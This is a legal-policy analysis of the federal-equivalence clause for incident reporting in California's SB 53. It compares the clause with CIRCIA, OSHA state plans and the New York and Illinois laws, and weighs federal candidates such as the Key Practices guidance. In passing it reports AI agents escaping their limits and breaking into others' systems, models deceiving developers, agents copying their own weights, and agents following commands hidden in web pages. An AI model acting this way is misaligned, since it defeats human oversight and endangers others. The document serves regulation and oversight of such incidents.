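Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). In its letter to the Legislature, the company said that frontier AI safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level", but that AI would advance before Washington reached agreement. It gave this as a reason to pass the state law, and the version of its letter in the September analysis contains no request for a federal alternative. After the signing, Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, again called federal standards essential to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

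Three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it. They had two complaints that bear on incident reporting. They said 15 days might be too short to establish all the facts, and they wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They did not ask for federal equivalence in the extracts from their letter that appear in the September analysis. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, did not ask for it in its published objections either, which concentrated on the definition of catastrophic risk and the burden of writing safety documents.

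The associations seem to have taken little interest in the clause even after it became law. In October, CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) warned that differences between the two states' policies could leave companies with a "medley of compliance burdens", but it did not mention the clause.

### Newsom's explanation

Newsom gave the fullest official account of the clause when he signed the bill on 29 September. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he wrote that AI oversight involves working jointly with the federal government, particularly on national security. He wrote that if the federal government adopted standards that "maintain or exceed" the protections in SB 53, California would need to align its rules so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He said the bill met this need by authorizing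 a "compliance pathway" for incident reporting.

That explanation presents the clause mainly as a way to prevent duplication. But Newsom added the condition that a federal standard maintain or exceed the state's protections, which is stricter than the statute's wording. A "substantially equivalent" standard might be slightly weaker than California's in some respects. Newsom's message cannot change the law, but it suggests how he would have wanted Cal OES, part of his own administration, to use its discretion.

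Newsom also recognized that the clause covers only part of the act. He asked the Legislature to watch for federal standards and make any further changes needed for alignment, while keeping SB 53's "high bar". So if Congress passed a law on safety frameworks or transparency reports, he expected state legislators to respond.

Newsom ended his message by saying that California was protecting its residents while "pressing the federal government to act on national standards". He was describing the whole law, but his statement is compatible with the committee's hope for a national reporting standard. Both he and the committee assumed that the federal standard did not yet exist, and he noted the absence of national AI safety standards in the same message.

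Wiener's statement in the September analysis lists the duty to report incidents to Cal OES among the bill's main features but does not mention the federal alternative. After the signing, he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. He did not say which provisions the governor had helped refine.

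OpenAI was more enthusiastic. A spokesperson told reporters that the law was "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" if the state implemented it correctly (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The spokesperson was probably referring to the clause, since it is the part of SB 53 that most directly lets a federal standard take the place of a state one. OpenAI has since gone further, calling in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* for federal legislation that would build the state laws' approaches into a single national regime.

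### Did critics object to the clause?

Some critics thought the Legislature had given too much away. Winshell (2025) reported in a San Francisco Public Press article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. According to the full headline, California traded away "safety and liability provisions". That description fits the loss of the audits and the cut in penalties better than the federal-equivalence clause, which removed no existing safety duty when it entered the bill.

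The more direct criticism came earlier, while SB 53 was still pending, and concerned OpenAI's letter. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called the proposal an attempt at "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that companies would choose whichever set of rules suited them best. The objection is strong against a system in which a signature is enough. It is less persuasive against the enacted clause, because Cal OES can refuse to designate a weak standard. It would become much stronger if Cal OES designated a document that was vague or unenforced.

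### Was the clause OpenAI's idea?

OpenAI plausibly influenced the clause, though the evidence is circumstantial. Its letter reached Newsom less than four weeks before the September amendments, and Wiener credited Newsom's help with the bill. Both the letter and the signing message use the phrase "compliance pathway". OpenAI then praised the law for bringing state and federal policy closer together, which it had asked for.

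None of this shows who drafted the clause. "Compliance pathway" is a common phrase in regulatory work, and Newsom had connected state AI policy with federal action in his veto message almost a year before the letter. Anthropic and others also preferred federal standards in principle. If OpenAI did prompt the clause, the final version left out most of what it wanted, including any credit for the EU Code and any relief from duties other than incident reporting.

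The most plausible account is that OpenAI's letter helped put federal equivalence on the agenda and that state officials accepted a limited version of it. But this is a guess about private negotiations. Drafts or correspondence between Newsom's office, Wiener and the companies could confirm or refute it. The clause's stated purpose is much better documented. Newsom wanted to spare companies duplicate reporting without lowering California's standard, and the Assembly's staff hoped the clause would encourage a national standard.

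## What does "substantially equivalent" mean, and how have other laws applied such tests?

SB 53 does not define "substantially equivalent" or list factors for Cal OES to use when comparing a federal reporting standard with the state's. Cal OES could define the phrase in the regulation that designates a federal document, or it could designate a document without defining the phrase, which would leave the question to a court if anyone sued. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) concludes that such clauses leave state officials broad discretion. Other statutes have used similar tests for decades, and they suggest which choices matter most.

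### The parts of a reporting standard

Two reporting standards can differ in at least seven ways:

| Part | California's rule | How a federal standard might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue | Only the largest companies, or only federal contractors |
| What triggers a report | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Includes near misses, or omits deception |
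| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, 30 days or "promptly" |
| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, any link to internal use | Logs and a root cause, or a bare notice |
| Who receives it | Cal OES, or another suitable authority in an emergency | A federal agency |
| Binding force | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | None, or far more |

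Cal OES can probably ignore the last three rows. The clause allows for voluntary guidance and for reports that go only to a federal agency. Subdivision (h), as reproduced by Counsel Stack, compares the federal document with what "this section" requires. SB 53's penalties are in a different section, so a federal standard without penalties could qualify.

That leaves who must report, what triggers a report, the deadline and the content. Content should be the easiest to match because California requires so little. The trigger is the hardest because a federal agency would use its own terms, so Cal OES would have to compare the events that each standard covers. The standards could overlap while each covers some events that the other doesn't.

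Deadlines are also hard to compare by length alone, because they can start at different moments. A federal rule might give developers 72 hours after they confirm an incident. If a company took a month to confirm that a model had deceived it, its federal report could be due later than its California report, which would be due 15 days after discovery.

A federal standard might also cover fewer companies than California's. Suppose it applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million but otherwise matched California's. It would be equivalent for a large frontier developer but would require nothing of a smaller one. On the literal reading of "to the extent that", a smaller developer could declare its intent to follow the federal standard, comply without doing anything, and owe California nothing. Cal OES could prevent this by limiting the designation to companies the federal standard covers,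 if a court accepted that the agency had that power.

### When a standard is stricter in one part and weaker in another

A federal standard will probably be stricter than California's in some parts and weaker in others. For example, a hypothetical standard A might require developers to report within five days and attach their logs, but not require them to report a model that deceives its own developer. A hypothetical standard B might require developers to report every case in which a model escapes its operator's control, even if nobody is hurt, but give them 30 days to do it. Both standards would otherwise match California's rules.

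On a part-by-part reading, neither standard qualifies, because each falls well short of California's in one part. A standard with a small shortfall, such as a deadline of 16 days, would still be "substantially" equivalent, but one that omitted a category of incident or doubled the deadline would not.

The best textual argument for this reading comes from the sentence about recipients, which says that a federal document "does not need to" require reports to California. If strength in one part could make up for weakness in another, that sentence would have been largely unnecessary, because a federal standard could already have qualified despite sending its reports elsewhere. By excusing this one difference, the Legislature implied that the others count. The phrase "or stricter than" also fits a comparison of individual requirements better. A five-day deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day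 one, but it is much less clear what would make a federal standard as a whole stricter than California's.

On the other reading, Cal OES would ask whether the standard as a whole does roughly the same job, so either standard might qualify. The best textual argument is that the Legislature applied the test to a document's "standards or requirements for critical safety incident reporting", taken together, and required only substantial equivalence, without saying that each requirement must match. Federal officials will not draft their documents to match SB 53's list, so a strict comparison could leave Cal OES with nothing to designate. A supporter of this reading could treat the sentence about recipients as clarifying that a federal document need not mention California.

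The part-by-part reading seems somewhat stronger, especially for triggers. A shorter deadline can compensate for a less detailed report, since both concern the same incident and the government can ask for more detail later. But a shorter deadline for some incidents doesn't help with incidents that developers never have to report. On this reading, standard A should fail because it omits deception, the only kind of incident that California requires developers to report before any harm occurs. Standard B is a closer case because the government would eventually get all the information California's rule requires, and more.

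The part-by-part reading is also safer for Cal OES if courts read "to the extent that" literally, because developers would then not have to tell anyone about incidents that a designated document omits.

### CIRCIA's exception for duplicate cyber reports

Congress faced a similar problem when it wrote the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The act requires certain operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy or water systems, to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. They must report ransom payments within 24 hours. Many of these companies already report to other federal agencies, so Congress created an exception for duplicate reports.

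The exception in the U.S. Code applies only if a law, regulation or contract requires the company to report "substantially similar information" to another federal agency "within a substantially similar timeframe". CISA must also have an agreement with that agency and a mechanism for sharing the reports. Until the agreement and the mechanism are in place, the company has to report to both CISA and the other agency.

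Congress thus set separate tests for content and timing, so a very fast report with too little information would not qualify. It also specified what a CIRCIA report must contain, where applicable, including the affected systems, the vulnerabilities exploited, the defenses in place and contact information for those believed responsible. That long list gives officials something definite to compare when deciding whether another report contains "substantially similar information." SB 53 lists only four items, which gives Cal OES much less to compare.

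Lawyers could cite CIRCIA on either side of the argument about SB 53. It shows that a part-by-part test is workable, but also that a legislature can write one explicitly by naming each part that has to match, which California's Legislature did not do.

Congress was stricter than California in three other ways. The exception applies only if the company has a legal or contractual duty to report elsewhere, so voluntary guidance cannot trigger it. Follow-up reports must qualify separately, so a company whose other regulator asks only for an initial report must still send updates to CISA. The company must also preserve data about the incident under CIRCIA, even if it files its report elsewhere.

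The sharing rules are the most important difference. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal sharing of incident reports*, a federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must pass it to CISA within 24 hours, or sooner if an agreement says so. The agreements must be in writing and, as far as practicable, public. Another provision of the U.S. Code requires them to have agencies share reports in time to meet CIRCIA's overall deadlines. If a company took its full 72 hours to report to another agency, and that agency took another 24 to share the report, CISA would receive it after 96 hours. The agreement would apparently have to prevent that, perhaps by requiring the agency to share the report immediately.

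The exception can also end without a new rule. CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) define a valid agreement as one that "has not expired or been terminated", so the exception would lapse with the agreement. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer is still deemed compliant until Cal OES revokes its regulation, even if the federal agency has stopped reading the reports.

California could not copy this system outright because a state, unlike Congress, cannot order a federal agency to share reports. Cal OES would have to get the reports from developers or persuade the agency to sign an agreement to share them.

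### California's health-privacy exception

California's data-breach law, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, uses a narrower form of deemed compliance. It requires businesses to notify Californians when someone acquires their unencrypted personal information without authorization, and it specifies what the notice must contain. Health insurers, most healthcare providers and some other organizations must also send breach notices under federal health-privacy rules, which have their own list of required contents.

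The Legislature treats an organization subject to both state and federal breach-notice rules as meeting the state's rules on the content of notices if it has "complied completely" with the federal rules on content. The organization is not exempt from any other part of the state section. An insurer can therefore send one letter in the federal format, but it must still meet California's deadline. Since January 2026, that has been 30 days from discovery in most cases, whereas the federal rules allow up to 60. If the breach affects more than 500 Californians, the insurer must also send the Attorney General a sample of the notice.

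This equivalence covers only one part of the law. The Legislature compared the two laws itself and named the federal provision that could substitute for the state's, so no agency had to judge whether they were close enough. The state kept its own deadline, so the longer federal deadline did not matter.

A developer could use the contrast with the breach law to argue for a broad reading of SB 53. The Legislature knew how to preserve the rest of a state duty, as it did in the breach law, yet in SB 53 it deemed the developer in compliance with "this section" as a whole. But the breach law requires complete compliance with the federal rule, while SB 53 grants credit only "to the extent" that the developer complies. The state could answer that this phrase has the same effect as the breach law's express reservation.

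### Workplace safety and the Arizona case

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 works in the opposite direction, allowing a state program to replace federal regulation. A state that wants to run its own workplace-safety program submits a plan to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The state's standards and enforcement must be "at least as effective" as the federal ones in providing safe workplaces.

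That test covers enforcement as well as written rules, so a state with excellent standards but few inspectors could fail it. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to consider whether a federal agency investigates reports or even reads them. The workplace test is also hard to apply, because effectiveness depends on results. In 2011 the Labor Department's inspector general found that OSHA had not determined whether state programs were at least as effective as its own.

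OSHA has often compared individual state rules with their federal counterparts. Arizona once let residential construction workers work up to 15 feet high without conventional fall protection, which federal rules generally required from six feet. OSHA rejected Arizona's standard in February 2015, even though it was only one part of a large state program, and Arizona went back to the federal rule.

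The 2022 dispute was wider. On 21 April OSHA proposed to revoke the final approval it had given Arizona's plan in 1985. It complained that the state had for years failed to keep up with federal standards, penalty levels and enforcement programs, and that it had not adopted an emergency COVID-19 rule for healthcare workplaces. Revocation would have left the state's program running but returned it to an earlier stage of approval, at which OSHA could enforce federal standards in Arizona alongside the state.

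Arizona responded by adopting standards it had been missing, tying its penalties to the federal levels and passing a law allowing it to adopt emergency standards. OSHA withdrew its proposal in February 2023, about ten months after making it, and Arizona kept its approval.

OSHA's threat seems to have worked, though Arizona might have made some of the changes anyway. It worked partly because OSHA could return to a field it already knew how to regulate and Arizona had something to lose. Cal OES would have less leverage over a federal agency. If it revoked a designation, the direct burden would fall on the developers that used it, who would have to report to California again. The agency would feel pressure from the threat only if those developers asked it to improve its standard.

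The workplace-safety act also deals better with the problem of missing information. Employers in states with their own programs must keep reporting to the federal government as if the state program did not exist, and the state agency must file its own reports. These reports give the federal government the information it needs to judge whether the arrangement is working, even though it has given up day-to-day enforcement in those states.

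### New York's clause

New York and Illinois both include federal-equivalence provisions in their frontier AI laws. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), Joseph Dunne of George Washington University treats these laws and California's as an apparently coordinated set. John Bailey compares the three in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, and groups them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey favors mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The three laws define critical safety incidents in almost identical words, so a federal standard that matched California's triggers should also match those of the other two states.

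The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had broader incident reporting and higher fines, but Governor Kathy Hochul pushed to bring it closer to SB 53, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The equivalence clause also came from California. Under the amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), an office in the state's Department of Financial Services "may" issue regulations designating federal laws, regulations or guidance. The test is again "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than", and the office must revoke a designation that no longer meets the conditions.

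New York's clause differs from California's in two significant ways. First, New York compares the federal standard only with its subdivision on the duty to report, which covers the triggers, the 72-hour deadline and the 24-hour emergency rule. The contents of a report are in another subdivision. A federal standard that required less information than New York's form could therefore qualify in New York, while in California the same shortfall would count against it. Second, deemed compliance replaces only the duty to report. Carnegie's summary makes the clause sound broader than it is by describing companies as complying with "the state requirements" when they meet the federal rule.

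New York also requires developers that use the federal route to send its office a copy of each report at the same time they send it to federal authorities. This fills the biggest gap in California's clause. The state learns of each incident as soon as federal authorities do, and it doesn't need federal officials to cooperate because the federal document doesn't have to mention New York.

A large developer that failed to send a copy would probably face a civil penalty, because New York penalizes failure to transmit any document the act requires. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

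The duty to send copies applies to reports "required by such federal standards", so a developer following voluntary guidance could argue that it has no duty to send copies because the guidance required no reports. The argument looks weak, since the clause expressly lets guidance serve as a federal standard, but New York's regulator could remove the doubt by addressing the question in the designation.

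### Illinois's clause

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, has an equivalence provision that is harder to satisfy but more generous to developers that can use it. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a federal document to meet California's reporting test and two tougher conditions. The document must address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the Illinois act, whereas California requires only that it be intended to assess, detect or mitigate such risk. It must also require large developers to have independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini both note that the audit condition departs from the other two states' laws.

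A federal document devoted only to incident reporting could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois. Illinois allows guidance documents to be designated, but voluntary guidance would probably fail even if it recommended an audit, because the audit condition applies to what the document "requires". The condition also differs slightly from the state's own audit requirement. State audits check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, while a federal audit must also cover incident reporting.

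In return, a developer that meets the designated standard is deemed in compliance with the whole act, to the extent that it meets that standard. Read literally, this could cover even the whistleblower protections, which no condition requires the federal document to match. The narrower reading of "to the extent" would avoid this result, and it matters more in Illinois than in California because the Illinois clause covers the whole act.

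Illinois also limited its emergency management agency's discretion. The agency, in consultation with the state's Attorney General, "shall" designate qualifying documents on its website. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which describes the signed law, also treats designation as mandatory. The agency still has to judge whether a document qualifies, but it would have trouble refusing to designate one that clearly did. Because it can make designations on its website, it should also be able to act much faster than Cal OES.

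The Illinois bill's provision for ending a designation is weaker. If the conditions for designation are no longer met, the agency must issue "updated guidance documents" on its website. A developer's deemed compliance ends if the developer revokes its declaration, but the bill mentions no other event that ends it. A developer might therefore argue that it could keep using a federal standard after the agency had removed it from the website. A standard the agency has removed is probably no longer "designated", but unlike California's text, the Illinois bill does not settle the point expressly.

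| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the state designates | Regulation | Regulation | Agency website |
| Must it designate a qualifying document? | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary state deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Are audits a condition? | No | No | Yes |
| What deemed compliance covers | The section on incident reporting | The duty to report incidents | The whole act |
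| Copy of federal reports to the state | Not required | Required | Not required |
| If the conditions lapse | The state must revoke | The state must revoke | The agency must update its website |

The states could also reach different decisions because their deadlines differ. A ten-day federal deadline would be stricter than California's but more than three times as long as New York's and Illinois's. California might designate the federal standard while the other two refused, and a developer would then have to file the federal report and two state reports. A developer would get the full benefit of all three clauses only if the federal standard had a deadline of about 72 hours and required audits.

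A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), took a very different approach. It would have deemed a developer compliant if the developer agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements or entered into a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI asked California for something similar in 2025. The Illinois act would also have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, whether or not they were as strict.

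### Sharing, review and revocation

Under every precedent here except Illinois's clause, the government that gives up its own rule still receives information. CIRCIA relies on agreements between agencies, the workplace-safety act on continued reports from employers, and New York on copies from developers. California's breach law still requires notice to the Attorney General. The simplest fix for SB 53 would be for the Legislature to adopt New York's sentence about copies.

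Until then, Cal OES could refuse to designate a federal document unless the agency that issued it signed a public agreement to share reports. This would be legally safer than making developers send copies. The agency might still refuse to sign, or sign and then share very little.

California might also learn of incidents from New York. A developer subject to both laws must report to New York within 72 hours or, if it uses the federal route there, send New York a copy of its federal report. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use an existing financial-regulatory platform to share confidential reports securely. This arrangement would help Cal OES even if no federal agency cooperated, but California would depend on New York's discretion,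 and New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in that state.

The workplace-safety act has the most demanding review requirement. OSHA must continually evaluate approved state plans, using the states' reports and its own inspections. SB 53 requires Cal OES to revoke a designation when the conditions lapse, but doesn't require it to check whether they have lapsed. Cal OES could commit to an annual comparison, using the list of parts as a template. It would need to know how many reports the federal agency had received and how long they took to arrive, which is another reason to settle information sharing before designating anything.

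CIRCIA's approach is the most useful model for revocation. Cal OES could make a designation expire after, say, two years unless renewed. It could also make the designation end if the federal agency closes its reporting channel or withdraws from a sharing agreement. Developers could object that SB 53 provides for revocation by Cal OES, not automatic expiry, but an agency that need not designate a standard at all can probably designate one for a limited time. An expiry date would also spare the state a months-long repeal.

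## Has any federal standard been designated, and would any qualify?

As of early December 2026, Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal standard, and no existing one clearly meets the statute's conditions. It had very little to consider until October, when three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on AI incidents (the "Key Practices"), a White House task force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately, and CISA sent its long-delayed CIRCIA rule to the White House for review. The Key Practices come closest to qualifying.

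### What Cal OES has done

Cal OES's main visible step has been to open a reporting channel. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, in a copy from August 2026, links to the portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries but mentions no designation, proposed regulation or plan to use the federal-equivalence clause. A general web search found none either. That search did not cover the California Regulatory Notice Register, where Cal OES would have to publish a proposal, so it could have missed a recent notice.

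A designation of the Key Practices through ordinary rulemaking could not have taken effect by now. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported on the guidance on 16 October. If Cal OES had published its notice that day, the comment period would have run until 30 November. If the Office of Administrative Law had then approved the regulation in December, it would normally take effect on 1 April 2027. The lack of a designation is therefore almost no evidence of what Cal OES thinks of the guidance.

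The Cal OES page says "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary because not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently under their voluntary practices. An opponent could later cite this statement against designating voluntary guidance. But the clause expressly allows guidance documents, and opting in to one makes it binding under state law.

### The federal candidates

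Cal OES has no federal AI reporting statute to designate. Fischer and Presta concluded in *AI Goes Off Script* (30 November 2026) that no federal law clearly requires companies to report "breakouts", in which AI agents escape the limits set for them and sometimes break into other organizations' computers. Several bills in Congress would change that. For now, the candidates for designation are the Key Practices, the task force's demand, the unfinished CIRCIA rule and a voluntary framework for testing models before release.

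The table compares them with SB 53. The last column concerns the clause's second condition, that the federal document be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

| | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Recipient | Binding force | Intended to address catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, any link to internal use | Cal OES, or another suitable authority in an emergency | Mandatory, with penalties up to $1 million for large developers | Yes |
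| Key Practices | Mainly organizations that train or evaluate advanced AI agents | Control incidents and near-misses | None in the agencies' announcement or press accounts | Companies should collect logs and analyze root causes | NIST, the NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Arguably |
| Task force's demand | AI developers | Incidents involving their models, with no known definition | "Immediately" | No known list | Federal officials, through a process still in development | Worded as a duty, with no clear legal basis | Unclear |
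| CIRCIA rule | Covered critical infrastructure organizations | Serious cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours, or 24 hours for ransom payments | Affected systems, vulnerabilities, defenses and more | CISA | Mandatory once in force | Probably not |
| June 2026 testing framework | Developers that take part | No known incident trigger | None known | None known for incidents | None known for incidents | Voluntary | Possibly |

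### The White House task force's demand

In early October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they had to disclose model incidents immediately and repair any damage promptly. The Force is a task force on advanced AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had prompted this first action by submitting visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The Force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

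A few days later, the Force held its first formal meeting and gave Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, the job of working out how companies should report incidents to federal officials. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, described the Force's subject as broad, covering breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. (A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.)

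No written standard seems to have come out of this yet. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published on 14 November, reported that Michael was still working with companies on standardized reporting protocols. It also reported that the Force had urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months, to encourage the companies to disclose critical incidents voluntarily. Emergent is a software company and relied on an unnamed official, so its account needs some caution. If it is right, the Force moved from threats to incentives within about five weeks.

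The demand almost certainly fails the clause's first condition. A deadline of "immediately" is stricter than 15 days, but Cal OES could not compare the triggers without knowing what counts as an incident. A public statement would also be hard to treat as a "guidance document" when the process it depends on does not yet exist.

The reported federal leniency does not exempt companies from SB 53. Federal agencies can decide how to use their own enforcement powers, but California's Attorney General could still sue a large developer that reported a critical safety incident only to the federal government.

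Michael's process could still become a strong candidate, since a standard covering breaches and jailbreaks as well as rogue agents might match more of California's triggers than the Key Practices do. The reporting rules would have to be public, because people could hardly comment on a proposed designation without seeing them. If the 120 days in Stan's headline started with the Force's announcement or its first meeting, they end in February 2027.

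The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a weaker candidate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September. Fischer and Presta described it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits, and Emergent called it nonbinding. Neither Emergent nor Fischer and Presta mentioned a duty to report incidents. A company pledge is also probably not a federal law, regulation or guidance document.

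The accord may eventually produce more detailed rules. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Cal OES could not designate a private organization's rules, however strict, unless a federal agency first adopted them or published them as its own guidance.

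### The June 2026 testing framework

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 deals mainly with the period before a model's release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Emergent reported that the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) test the models. CAISSI appears to be the latest name for the federal testing body previously called CAISI.

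An executive order might well count as a federal law or guidance document. The main obstacle is that neither account of the framework describes any standard for reporting incidents. A test can reveal that a model could help someone build a weapon, but that is a finding about the model's capabilities, and it can be made without anything having gone wrong. If a model escaped its limits during a government test, the evaluators might see it, but that would not oblige a company to report the same behavior when it occurred elsewhere.

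The framework could contain a reporting term that outsiders do not know about. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. Cal OES could not show that an unpublished standard was substantially equivalent to California's, and developers could not tell what they would be agreeing to follow.

Testing agreements between companies and federal evaluators have the same problem, and Cal OES probably could not designate a private contract anyway. CAISI could avoid both problems by publishing general terms that include a reporting standard. Cal OES could then evaluate those terms as federal guidance, whether or not a company had signed an agreement.

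### The CIRCIA rule

CIRCIA would be much easier to enforce than the other candidates, but its final rule is not yet in force. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. A later search of news coverage found no sign that it had been published. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed a statutory deadline of October 2025 to finish it. The White House has historically cleared many final rules within a few weeks, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), but this review had lasted more than nine weeks by 5 December.

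The final text may differ considerably from the proposal. Many commenters asked CISA to narrow the rule, reduce its burden and align it with other federal reporting requirements. According to Wiley, commenters also wanted CISA to take state requirements into account. The draft sent to the White House is not public. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Other organizations can report voluntarily, and the law may protect what they submit from disclosure.

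Even if CISA published the rule, it would probably fail both of the clause's main conditions. Its reporting trigger does not fit most of the incidents that concern California. Under CIRCIA, the organization that experiences a cyber incident reports it. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital might have to report the attack, but the agent's developer would not have to merely because its model was responsible. CIRCIA also would not cover a model that deceived its developer without causing a cyber incident.

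CISA's approach in its current voluntary form is far from California's. The agency updated the form in November and now uses it to ask whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, as Mascellino described. An AI agent that exceeded its instructions might have used hacking techniques, but none of these categories directly identifies the agent as the cause. CISA has not announced whether it will use the form under CIRCIA.

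CIRCIA and SB 53 overlap in one important area, the theft of model weights. If CIRCIA's final rule covered a particular AI developer, it could require the developer to report a break-in in which weights were stolen, even if nobody was hurt. That would be stricter than California's rule, and the 72-hour deadline would usually be stricter too. But CIRCIA's 24-hour deadline applies to ransom payments, so it does not replace California's emergency rule for imminent danger to life.

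The second condition is also difficult to meet, because it is hard to call CIRCIA a measure intended to address catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined that risk as one arising from a developer's work with a frontier model, and CIRCIA would apply in the same way if no such model existed. Congress wrote CIRCIA to help the government respond to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and CISA's draft definitions concern information systems of every kind, including those that control industrial equipment. A supporter of designation could still argue that a cyberattack on a power grid could cause deaths and damage on the scale that SB 53 covers.

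### What the Key Practices cover

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for managing incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. An agent, in this sense, is an AI system that can receive information from its surroundings and carry out actions on its own to reach a goal. The practices follow five stages:

- **Prepare:** limit what agents can access, and get staff ready to respond.
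- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring works.
- **Respond:** preserve and analyze evidence, and shut down unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** confirm that containment works before restarting the agents.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify the government (practice 9) and share information publicly (practice 10).

The agencies define a control incident, the central term, as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures their operator imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. For instance, if an agent obeyed commands that an attacker had hidden in a web page, the agencies would not treat the agent's actions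 as the primary cause of a control incident.

An event can qualify without affecting anyone outside the company or involving a computer break-in. The agencies' examples include agents making unauthorized financial transactions, contacting outsiders without permission and moving machinery in unauthorized ways. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

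The NSA's announcement makes this definition sound narrower by describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). The guidance does not require real-world impacts. If Cal OES designated the Key Practices, it would need to make clear that the guidance's definition prevails over the announcement's.

### How the triggers compare with California's

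The Key Practices cover many events that California's rules do not. Except in deception cases, California requires a report only after serious harm, and Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met that threshold. Under the Key Practices, an agent that left its test environment and was stopped before it did any damage could easily qualify as a control incident. Johnson reported that many researchers at frontier AI companies thought hundreds or even thousands of such escapes might have happened over the summer of 2026. If a standard led companies to report even a small share of these, the government would learn much more about loss of control than it has from SB 53.

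But the Key Practices also omit events that California covers, as a comparison with the four kinds of critical safety incident shows:

1. **Tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury.** If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server without instructions, this would be a control incident. If a human thief stole them, it would not, because no agent acted on its own.
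2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** A model that caused a disaster after evading human control would be covered. A model that helped a terrorist make a biological weapon would not be, since it did what its user asked. The same would usually be true of a cyberattack that a criminal ordered an agent to carry out, even if no human supervised the attack itself.
3. **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** The Key Practices cover most such cases without requiring any injury. They might not cover a case in which an outsider's hidden commands caused the developer to lose control.
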